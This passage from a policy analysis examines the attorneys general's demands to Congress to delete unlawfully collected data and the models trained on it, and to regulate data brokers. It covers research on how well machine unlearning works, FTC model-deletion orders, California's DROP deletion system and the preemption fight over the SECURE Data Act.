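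Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms. On 12 November EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill, require court approval for backdoor searches and close the data broker loophole. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) reported on the campaign. Reformers, who in the spring had wanted to attach a purchase ban to a must-pass bill, were now trying to stop their opponents from using the same tactic to avoid a separate debate.

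House and Senate negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed a renewal and a warrant rule as possibilities for the final defense bill. There was also no public sign that negotiators had agreed to limit data purchases. Section 702 was therefore still lapsed in early December, agencies were still collecting under the March approval, and Congress had not passed the GSRA.

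None of the four members of Congress who received the attorneys general's letter appears to have published a reply. No evidence links the letter to the lapse. Congress had been arguing about backdoor searches for years before the letter, and accounts of the June impasse focus on that argument and on Pulte. The letter may have added some support for the GSRA, but the bill and the campaign to tie data purchases to the renewal both predate the letter.

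## Deleting unlawfully collected data and the models built on them

In the fourth demand of the letter from the New Mexico Department of Justice, the attorneys general ask Congress to make federal agencies delete "unlawfully collected data about private individuals", along with algorithms trained on that data or used with it to make high-stakes decisions. This demand concerns data and software the agencies already have, while the purchase ban and the warrant requirement would mainly affect what they do in future.

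This demand protects "private individuals," not only Americans, so a foreign student could benefit from it. The attorneys general do not specify whether the unlawful collection must have been by the agency or by the broker that sold it the data.

The words "trained or used" cover both models trained on the data and tools that only search it. A trained model has learned patterns from the data and can apply them to new cases. A search tool such as Webloc's map only looks up records, so it finds nothing once they are deleted. The demand could also reach a general-purpose language model if an agent had asked it about an unlawfully collected record, even though the model had learned nothing from that record. Deleting the model would then achieve little, and it would make more sense to delete the record and review any decision the agent based on the answer.

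### Why deleting the records is not enough

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, software runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The finished model runs without the examples, so deleting them does not change the model.

Suppose ICE bought the location records of 100,000 phones, including that of the woman with the weather app, and used them to train a model that predicts from a phone's daytime movements where its owner sleeps. Deleting the records would stop agents from looking up where she had been, but it would not remove the model's prediction of her home address, which might be in a case file or another agency's database. Even if ICE also deleted the predictions, it could still use the model to find other people's homes.

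ICE could remove the records' influence by training a new model on lawful data alone and destroying every copy of the old one. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, but most methods for large models are approximate and cannot guarantee this result. A filter that blocks certain answers does not change the underlying model at all. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) treats removing data from a training set and suppressing a model's outputs as separate goals.

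### How well machine unlearning works

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details such as email addresses. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2, on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, which a federal regulator had made public. After applying each method, they asked the model for the details directly, then trained it further on just 50 examples to see whether the details would come back. For comparison, they trained another model without the Enron emails.

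The table shows two of the methods, each with access to a fifth of the private data. NPO makes the original answers less likely, while RMU changes how the model represents the information internally.

| Model | Details recovered by asking | Details recovered after extra training | Score on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| After NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| After RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
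| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

NPO would have looked almost perfect to an auditor who only asked questions, but the extra training brought back nearly as many details as it drew from the original model. The model that had never seen the emails still got 13 percent right, perhaps because the 50 examples helped it guess how Enron addresses were formed. RMU came fairly close to that 13 percent, but the model lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

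Information can also remain in a model after unlearning, even if the model no longer outputs it when asked. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained models on invented details of 400 people and then applied five unlearning methods. One method made a model produce nonsense when asked for a postcode. It had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the model's ranking, so the researchers recovered nearly 97 percent of the postcode information by choosing the lowest-ranked letter or digit at each step. That test covered only five people's postcodes, and the researchers had full access to the model.

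Results on compression, which developers use to make models cheaper to run, are mixed. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found that compression restored unlearned content even in models that had passed an audit before being compressed. Hu and colleagues recovered little through compression alone, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a newer unlearning method whose effects survived compression on two standard tests.

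All of these experiments used language models, which can repeat facts about individuals. A model that predicts where people sleep might reveal little about anyone in its training data, but ICE would still benefit from having used their records. Such a model could also be small enough to retrain without much computing power. If Congress accepted unlearning as a substitute for retraining, it should at least require agencies to test whether the data can still be recovered from the model.

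### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

US regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models, a remedy known as model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC has done so mainly under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected data from Facebook users, to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it, according to Locke Lord (2024).

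The 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, dealt separately with records, derived data and models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete photos and videos from users who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete numerical descriptions of users' faces made without their express consent, and any models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information. The company had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury. According to Mintz (2024), by January 2022 it had renamed itself Paravision and reported that it had deleted the models.

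The FTC has also used a children's privacy law against the companies behind Kurbo, a diet app for children, which agreed in 2022 to pay $1.5 million and delete models built with improperly obtained data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that model deletion could become a standard penalty even where a company's models were not the real issue. Later orders covered the education company Edmodo, Amazon's Ring cameras and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose case was mainly about harm from its use of facial recognition. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, distinguishes deletion based on how a company used a model from deletion based on where its data came from, while the attorneys general combine the two in a single clause.

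The most relevant order concerns Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold phone location data to police and other government agencies. The FTC alleged that the companies had used people's data, including for government purposes, without verifying their consent. FTC (2025) announced the final order that January. The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave the companies 60 days to delete location data collected without express consent and 90 days to delete any "model, algorithm, or derived data" developed from it. They could keep the material if they obtained proof of consent or made it impossible to link to individuals.

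The order did much less about copies that customers already had. The companies only had to tell recent customers that the FTC required such data to be deleted. The order's definition of location data also excluded data that federal agencies used for national security, a term broad enough to include "internal security", and data that federal police used to respond to an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. An agency could therefore keep a model trained on Venntel's data after Venntel had destroyed its own.

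The FTC could not have ordered the agency to delete that model too, because the FTC Act lets it act against "persons, partnerships, or corporations", which does not include federal agencies. The FTC can pursue a contractor that breaks the law, so it might be able to order the deletion of a model that a private company runs for ICE, but not one that ICE owns and runs itself. Congress would have to create a separate duty for agencies and decide who enforces it. The attorneys general do not suggest an enforcer. An inspector general's recommendation might not be enough, since ICE refused to follow one on location data in 2023.

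Most of the FTC's orders were settlements, so they give little guidance on how a court would rule on a contested demand for model deletion. The FTC's approach can also change with its leadership. In March 2026 it settled with the dating app OkCupid over user photos that OkCupid had given to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the proposed order lacked the continuing compliance program found in many earlier ones. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, said it had deleted about three million photos and the models trained on them.

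### What the GSRA would require agencies to destroy

The GSRA's purchase rules contain several duties to destroy data but do not mention trained models. Under the Senate text, an agency that must destroy data because another government body obtained it in a forbidden way also may not use "any information derived from" it. For protected people's records in mixed compilations, the bill prohibits only the sharing of derived information.

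ICE's prediction of the woman's home address would almost certainly count as derived information, and probably also as personal data, which under the bill includes derived data. The model that made the prediction is harder to classify. Its parameters come from the records of 100,000 phones, and usually nobody could link those parameters to any one owner. A court might still decide that the whole model was information derived from the data. ICE would then have to stop using the model if the data had come from another agency, but it could keep the model in storage, because the duty to destroy covers only the personal data itself.

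The ban on using unlawfully obtained data as evidence would not solve this problem either. It might cover a prediction about someone in the original records. But if ICE used the model with lawful data to find a different person's home, that person would have to argue that the way ICE trained the model tainted the prediction. Congress could solve this by adding models "developed in whole or in part" from forbidden data to the list of things an agency must destroy, as the FTC has done in its orders.

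### Data that agencies bought lawfully

The courts have not decided whether agencies can lawfully buy location data without a warrant. If they can, the fourth demand would not apply to most past purchases, and ICE could keep both the records from the 100,000 phones and the model built on them. A new ban on purchases might not change that, because courts generally presume that a law does not apply to past events unless Congress clearly says so.

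Some past purchases might qualify as unlawful, such as those that agencies made without the required privacy assessments. The agencies could reply that the data was lawful to collect even though they skipped a required step. Data from Venntel might also qualify if "unlawfully collected" includes collection by a broker. However, Venntel settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, so an agency could dispute whether Venntel collected the data unlawfully.

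Congress could avoid these disputes by requiring agencies to delete any data that the new ban would have stopped them from buying, whenever they bought it. The GSRA's rule on sharing already uses similar language. It covers data that another government body got in a way that "would violate" the ban, which, read literally, could include purchases from before the ban. ICE might then have to destroy old location data it had received from a local police department but be allowed to keep old data it had bought itself. The sponsors probably did not intend that result, and requiring deletion regardless of purchase date would remove the inconsistency.

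Applying the rule to old purchases would be less unfair than most retroactive laws, because it would not punish anyone for purchases that were legal at the time. Agencies would still lose information they had paid for, and investigations that relied on it could be disrupted. Congress could give agencies a deadline and let them keep specific records they obtained a warrant for.

### Objections to deletion

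Deleting a model can be expensive, and the agency might need it for urgent work such as finding missing children. The agency might also have trained it on millions of lawful records and a few thousand unlawful ones. Chen and colleagues describe retraining a large language model from scratch as computationally infeasible. Deletion would be easier to justify for a model built mainly on unlawful data than for one trained on a little of it by mistake. In the second case, Congress could let the agency retrain the model and, for a limited time, use the old one in emergencies.

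Agencies could also plan for deletion. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a system that averages the answers of many smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. If one part turned out to be unlawful, the agency could drop the model trained on it and keep the rest. Keeping purchased data out of training would be simpler still. If an AI assistant only searches a database, the agency can cut off its access to the unlawful records without changing the model.

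The argument for penalizing agencies is that they would otherwise have a reason to break the rules. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of restricted material to train AI, argues that a company has "laundered the benefit of the violation" if it can delete the data and keep what its model learned. A federal agency does not sell its models for profit, but it could value being able to find people enough to risk an order to delete the records afterward.

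Deletion could also destroy evidence. A defendant might need the original records to show that ICE had searched them unlawfully or that its model had made a mistake. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, including for pending lawsuits. The company had to describe what it kept and confirm its deletion within 30 days after the duty to preserve it ended. The GSRA has a similar exception for Section 702 data, but agencies must store the material separately and use it only for the litigation. These exceptions help people who already know they have a case. To protect others, Congress could require agencies to notify people before deleting records that affected a decision about them.

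Proving that a model learned from unlawful data may be the hardest practical problem. Measuring how one record affected a finished model is very difficult, and tests for whether a model saw a record at all can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues tried one such test, which scored 0.436 on their original model and 0.424 on an unlearned version, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test therefore could not show that the emails had been used in training or that unlearning had changed anything.

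A deletion rule could avoid such tests by adopting the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording, which requires showing only that a company used the data in developing a model, without measuring the effect. Good training records would make this easy to check, so Congress could require agencies to keep them and presume that a model used unlawful data if they were missing. Congress would also have to decide how far the rule extends, a question the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) raised about the Everalbum order. If ICE used its location model to produce training examples for a second model, the second would benefit from the unlawful records without processing them. A rule that ignored the second model would be easy to evade, but one that covered every later model could force ICE to destroy systems only remotely connected to the original data.

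## Regulating data brokers and protecting state privacy laws

The fifth demand applies to the companies that sell personal data, regardless of who buys it. In the New Mexico Department of Justice letter, the attorneys general ask Congress for a "nationwide baseline" of rules for data brokers, which states could exceed. Unlike a ban on federal purchases, such rules could also protect people from private buyers, such as a stalker looking for a former partner.

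### The four state laws in the letter

The attorneys general cite laws in Vermont, Texas, Oregon and California as examples. All four require data brokers to register with the state and pay a fee. The table compares the laws as they stood at the time of the letter.

| State | What brokers must disclose | One request to delete from all brokers | Fine for not registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Data breaches, ways to opt out, and whether they sell minors' data | No | $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year |
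| Texas | Data practices and ways to opt out | No | At least $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year |
| Oregon | Contact details and whether people can opt out | No | Up to $500 a day, with a limit of $10,000 a year |
| California | Types of sensitive data collected and certain kinds of buyers | Yes | $200 a day |

People can use a registry to see which companies may have their data, but in the first three states they must then contact each broker separately. A large broker might also find it cheaper to pay $10,000 a year than to reveal its business.

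California's disclosures are the most useful for tracing federal purchases. Brokers must report whether they shared or sold data in the past year to the federal government, a state government, law enforcement, developers of generative AI, or buyers in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. They name only the category of recipient, so a disclosure can show that a broker sold to the federal government but not that the buyer was ICE. The disclosures may also be wrong. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a warning from the California Privacy Protection Agency, says the agency has seen brokers file false information. The $200 daily fine for false information applies even when the error is unintentional.

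Mondaq counted only these four states with broker laws in early 2026. Eight states, including Vermont, considered deletion laws like California's that year, and the attorneys general of six of them signed the March letter. Connecticut, one of the six, has since passed a law creating a broker registry.

### How California's deletion request works

California's Delete Act set up the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to the public on 1 January 2026. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the process. If the woman with the weather app lives in Sacramento, she first proves her California residency through a separate state system. She then enters details such as her name, email address and phone number, and can add her phone's advertising ID, her car's identification number and an ID from her television.

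DROP immediately turns each detail into a scrambled code, a process called hashing. The same email address always produces the same code, so two parties can check whether they have the same address without showing it to each other. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download the coded requests, hash their own records in the same way and look for matches.

A broker that finds a match must delete everything it holds about the person within 45 days, except exempt information. If the person's details match several people in its files, the broker can keep the data but must stop selling it. One request is enough, because brokers must check for new requests and newly collected data every 45 days. Each broker reports what it did, and the person can look up the results, which may take up to 90 days to appear.

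This process can fail for location data because a location broker may know her phone only by its advertising ID. If she leaves that optional field blank, the broker may find no match for her name or email address and report that it has no record of her. If she later resets the ID, she would probably have to add the new one to her request. People who do not know what an advertising ID is are therefore the least likely to get their location data deleted.

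Sign-ups, which take less than ten minutes, rose from about 280,000 in late April to 450,000 in early August and more than 550,000 by the start of October. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), 99 percent of the people who made requests had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 percent had data deleted by 100 or more. But more than 650 brokers are registered, and the figures do not show how many of the deletions involved location data.

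The results also rely on what brokers report about themselves. In *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*, White reported from the agency's August board meeting that independent audits, required every three years, do not begin until 2028. The board voted to raise the yearly registration fee from $6,000 to $9,500. One privacy professional told the board it should cover the cost with fines from unregistered brokers, because higher fees burden the companies that follow the law.

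The law firm Fenwick notes that a data broker can owe $200 per deletion request for each day it fails to delete the data as required. A broker that was 30 days late on 10,000 requests could therefore owe $60 million.

Penalties for failing to register are much smaller. In September CalPrivacy announced a $36,400 fine against a Virginia broker that had registered late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The fine equals $200 a day for 182 days. CalPrivacy's *Stipulated Final Order* (2026) records that the company, SalesIntel, advertised more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers. It was one of six companies the agency penalized under the Delete Act between June and August, according to CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*. The case shows that California can act against an out-of-state broker that does business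 with Californians.

### Mobilewalla and enforcement after the harm

Outside these states, people mostly depend on the FTC to act against brokers that have already misused their data. The attorneys general cite the example of Mobilewalla, a Georgia company that bought detailed, time-stamped location records for individual phones, combined them and sold licenses to use the results.

In December 2024 the FTC accused Mobilewalla of selling data that revealed people's visits to medical facilities, places of worship, LGBTQ+ services, and homeless and domestic abuse shelters. The attorneys general say the company tracked residents of domestic violence shelters. The FTC's final order of January 2025 prohibits Mobilewalla from selling sensitive location data and from misrepresenting how it collects, uses, deletes or discloses people's information.

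The order came too late for anyone whose record of visiting a shelter had already reached a buyer. It binds only Mobilewalla, so another broker could sell similar records until the FTC investigated it too. Mobilewalla can also still sell some less sensitive location data, which might be enough to show police which phones were near a robbed store.

The attorneys general want Congress to turn the limits in such orders into rules for the whole industry and give regulators the power to audit brokers. They are particularly concerned about state programs that give survivors of domestic violence a substitute mailing address, usually a post office box. No nationwide rule requires brokers to exclude these addresses from their data. A broker that combines such an address with a survivor's shopping habits or other records can reveal roughly where she lives.

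A rule that applied before any sale would protect her better than an order against a broker afterward, but regulators would still need to check compliance. Mobilewalla's customers could not have known from a privacy policy alone whether the company had removed every shelter from its data, and the addresses of many shelters are secret.

### The 2024 ban on sales to foreign adversaries

Congress has already passed one law restricting who data brokers can sell to. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars them from selling, licensing or otherwise providing Americans' identifiable sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies those countries control. The law is meant to stop hostile governments from using the data for blackmail or surveillance.

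The attorneys general argue that the "very same risks" exist when brokers sell to American buyers. Besides the cheap military records that Duke researchers bought, they cite lists of potential advertising targets on a prominent US marketing platform. These included a list of government employees described as national security "decision makers" and a list of people who worked for companies that make and export defense technology.

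The risks differ, because an American buyer such as a car dealer is unlikely to blackmail the colonels on a list. But it can resell the list or lose it in a data breach. The law prohibits some of these transfers but is hard to enforce once the data has changed hands several times.

Even direct sales may continue. More than two dozen brokers told California they had sold data to buyers in the four countries or shared it with them, according to CalPrivacy's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). Some of that data may fall outside the federal ban, and some of the brokers' answers may be mistakes, but those answers would be a good place for the FTC to start looking.

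The 2024 law is also a possible model for enforcing limits on federal purchases. The FTC cannot punish ICE for buying location data, but if Congress made it illegal for brokers to sell the data to ICE, the FTC could punish the brokers. The attorneys general do not propose such a ban, which would give brokers a reason to refuse a sale even if the agency's lawyers had approved it.

### The bill that could displace state privacy laws

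The last part of the fifth demand, that federal rules should not preempt stronger state laws, became important on 21 April, when Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, and eight cosponsors introduced the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), known as the SECURE Data Act. The bill would create national privacy rights and a federal registry of data brokers.

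Under Section 15 of the SECURE Data Act, no state may "prescribe, maintain, or enforce" a law that "relates to" the act's provisions, according to Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*. Because the act has its own section on data brokers, California's registry and deletion system would be obvious candidates for preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* concluded that the bill could preempt the Delete Act and similar registries.

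Courts might read section 15 more narrowly. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act*, an analysis of the bill's effects on advertisers, notes that the bill lacks the usual statement that Congress intends to displace state law. A judge might therefore preserve state protections on subjects the bill barely covers, such as biometric data. That reasoning would help the Delete Act less, since the bill covers brokers directly.

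The federal registry would reveal less than California's does. Under the congressional text, brokers would list their contact details, the kinds of data they sell, recent data breaches and whether they vet buyers. They would not have to disclose sales to the government or police. If California had to close its registry, the public would lose one of its few ways to learn which brokers supply federal agencies.

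The woman in Sacramento would also have to ask each broker to delete her data, instead of filing a single request. A broker could refuse a request about pseudonymized data if it kept the information needed to identify her separate and secure. A location broker that had only her advertising ID might argue that it met this condition, even though an agency could use the same records to find her name.

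Business groups want one national rule because they find it costly to follow many different ones. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee on 3 June that small businesses were struggling with the states' varying requirements, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Supporters counted 22 states with privacy laws. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, said the country was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate.

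The bill would give new rights to people in the other 28 states, which is an advantage over leaving the matter to the states. But Congress could do that without taking stronger rights away from Californians, as 16 attorneys general, California's privacy agency and Hawaii's consumer protection office argued in a letter on 2 June, Bonta, Kemp and colleagues' *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). Thirteen of the 16 had signed the March letter. New Mexico's Torrez did not sign this time, but New Hampshire's John Formella, a Republican, did.

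Bonta and colleagues want federal law to set "a floor, not a ceiling". They note that federal laws on medical records and children's online privacy allow stronger state rules. In 2013, for example, California extended its medical privacy law to software such as fitness apps that store a user's diagnosis. They warn that a federal ceiling would freeze the rules until Congress acted again, which can take a long time, as with the Privacy Act of 1974 and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986.

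They also object to weak enforcement. Companies would get 45 days to fix any violation before facing action, and states could not win civil penalties. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the act, which would exclude CalPrivacy.

Companies would still face some differences between states under a federal minimum, so it would not fully resolve the complaint about costs. That complaint is less convincing for data brokers, because only a handful of states have broker laws. Congress could exempt those laws from preemption and still give most businesses a single set of rules.

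StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act* reported that the subcommittee split along party lines over the bill. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in late August. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What states can do alone

A state can stop its own police from buying data. Montana was the first state to close the data broker loophole for its own government, with SB 282, which took effect in October 2025. The law restricts purchases of sensitive data, including precise phone locations, that agencies would otherwise need a warrant or other legal process to get. The signers of the March letter could ask their own legislatures for a similar law. Such a law would go further than the GSRA, which would only make state and local police report their purchases.

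Montana's law does not bind an FBI agent working in Montana. Since 1819 the Supreme Court has held that states cannot control the federal government's operations. States also cannot single out the federal government or its contractors for worse treatment. In 2022 the Court unanimously struck down a Washington state law that made it easier for certain federal contract workers to claim compensation for illness, because it imposed costs on the federal government that other employers did not face. A state law against selling location data only to federal agencies would probably fail for the same reason.

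A ban on selling the data to anyone would have a better chance. Maryland bans companies from selling sensitive data, including precise locations, and Oregon bans the sale of precise location data. These laws do not single out federal buyers, and they protect people who never fill in a deletion form.

Even a general ban might face a challenge if it seriously interfered with federal work. California's ban on privately run detention centers was not limited to immigration detention, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2022 because it would have prevented ICE from using the contractors it relied on. A broker could argue that a sales ban similarly interferes with ICE's investigations. The state could reply that ICE would still have its own officers and records, and the power to demand data.

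States can also refuse to help. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government cannot order state officers to carry out a federal program, so a state could forbid its police from running Webloc searches for ICE or sharing the results with it. That would stop cooperation like the search in Goliad County, but ICE could still buy its own license.

### How much data agencies could still buy

Registration alone would not remove any records from the market. It might discourage brokers from selling to the FBI if they did not want customers or journalists to know, but the FBI could buy from others.

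Deletion requests remove some records, but only about 550,000 Californians, or 1.4 percent of the state's population, have used DROP so far. If 1,000 Californians attended a protest and were typical of the state, about 14 of them would have made a request. Even if every request had worked, an agency searching for phones at the protest would find almost as many as it would have without the deletions. But deletion could make it much harder for the agency to trace where any one of those 14 people had been before the protest.

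Exemptions in the Delete Act also keep some data available. Brokers can keep public records and information that people gave them directly, so the weather app may be able to keep the woman's location even after the brokers that bought it have deleted their copies. The act also exempts some information covered by other privacy laws, such as certain credit and insurance records. Some of the data that ICE buys from large companies such as LexisNexis may fall under these exemptions.

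DROP accepts requests only from California residents. A Nevada resident whose phone is tracked during a weekend in San Diego cannot use it. California could also have difficulty punishing a foreign company that does no business in the state.

National rules would close most of these geographic gaps, but their effect on agencies would depend on which rules Congress chose. If it copied California's deletion system, agencies could still buy data on everyone who had not made a request. If it prohibited sales of precise location data, as Maryland and Oregon do, agencies and other buyers would lose most of their supply. In their fifth demand, the attorneys general ask only for openness and consumer control, so Congress could meet it and still let agencies buy nearly all the data they can buy now.
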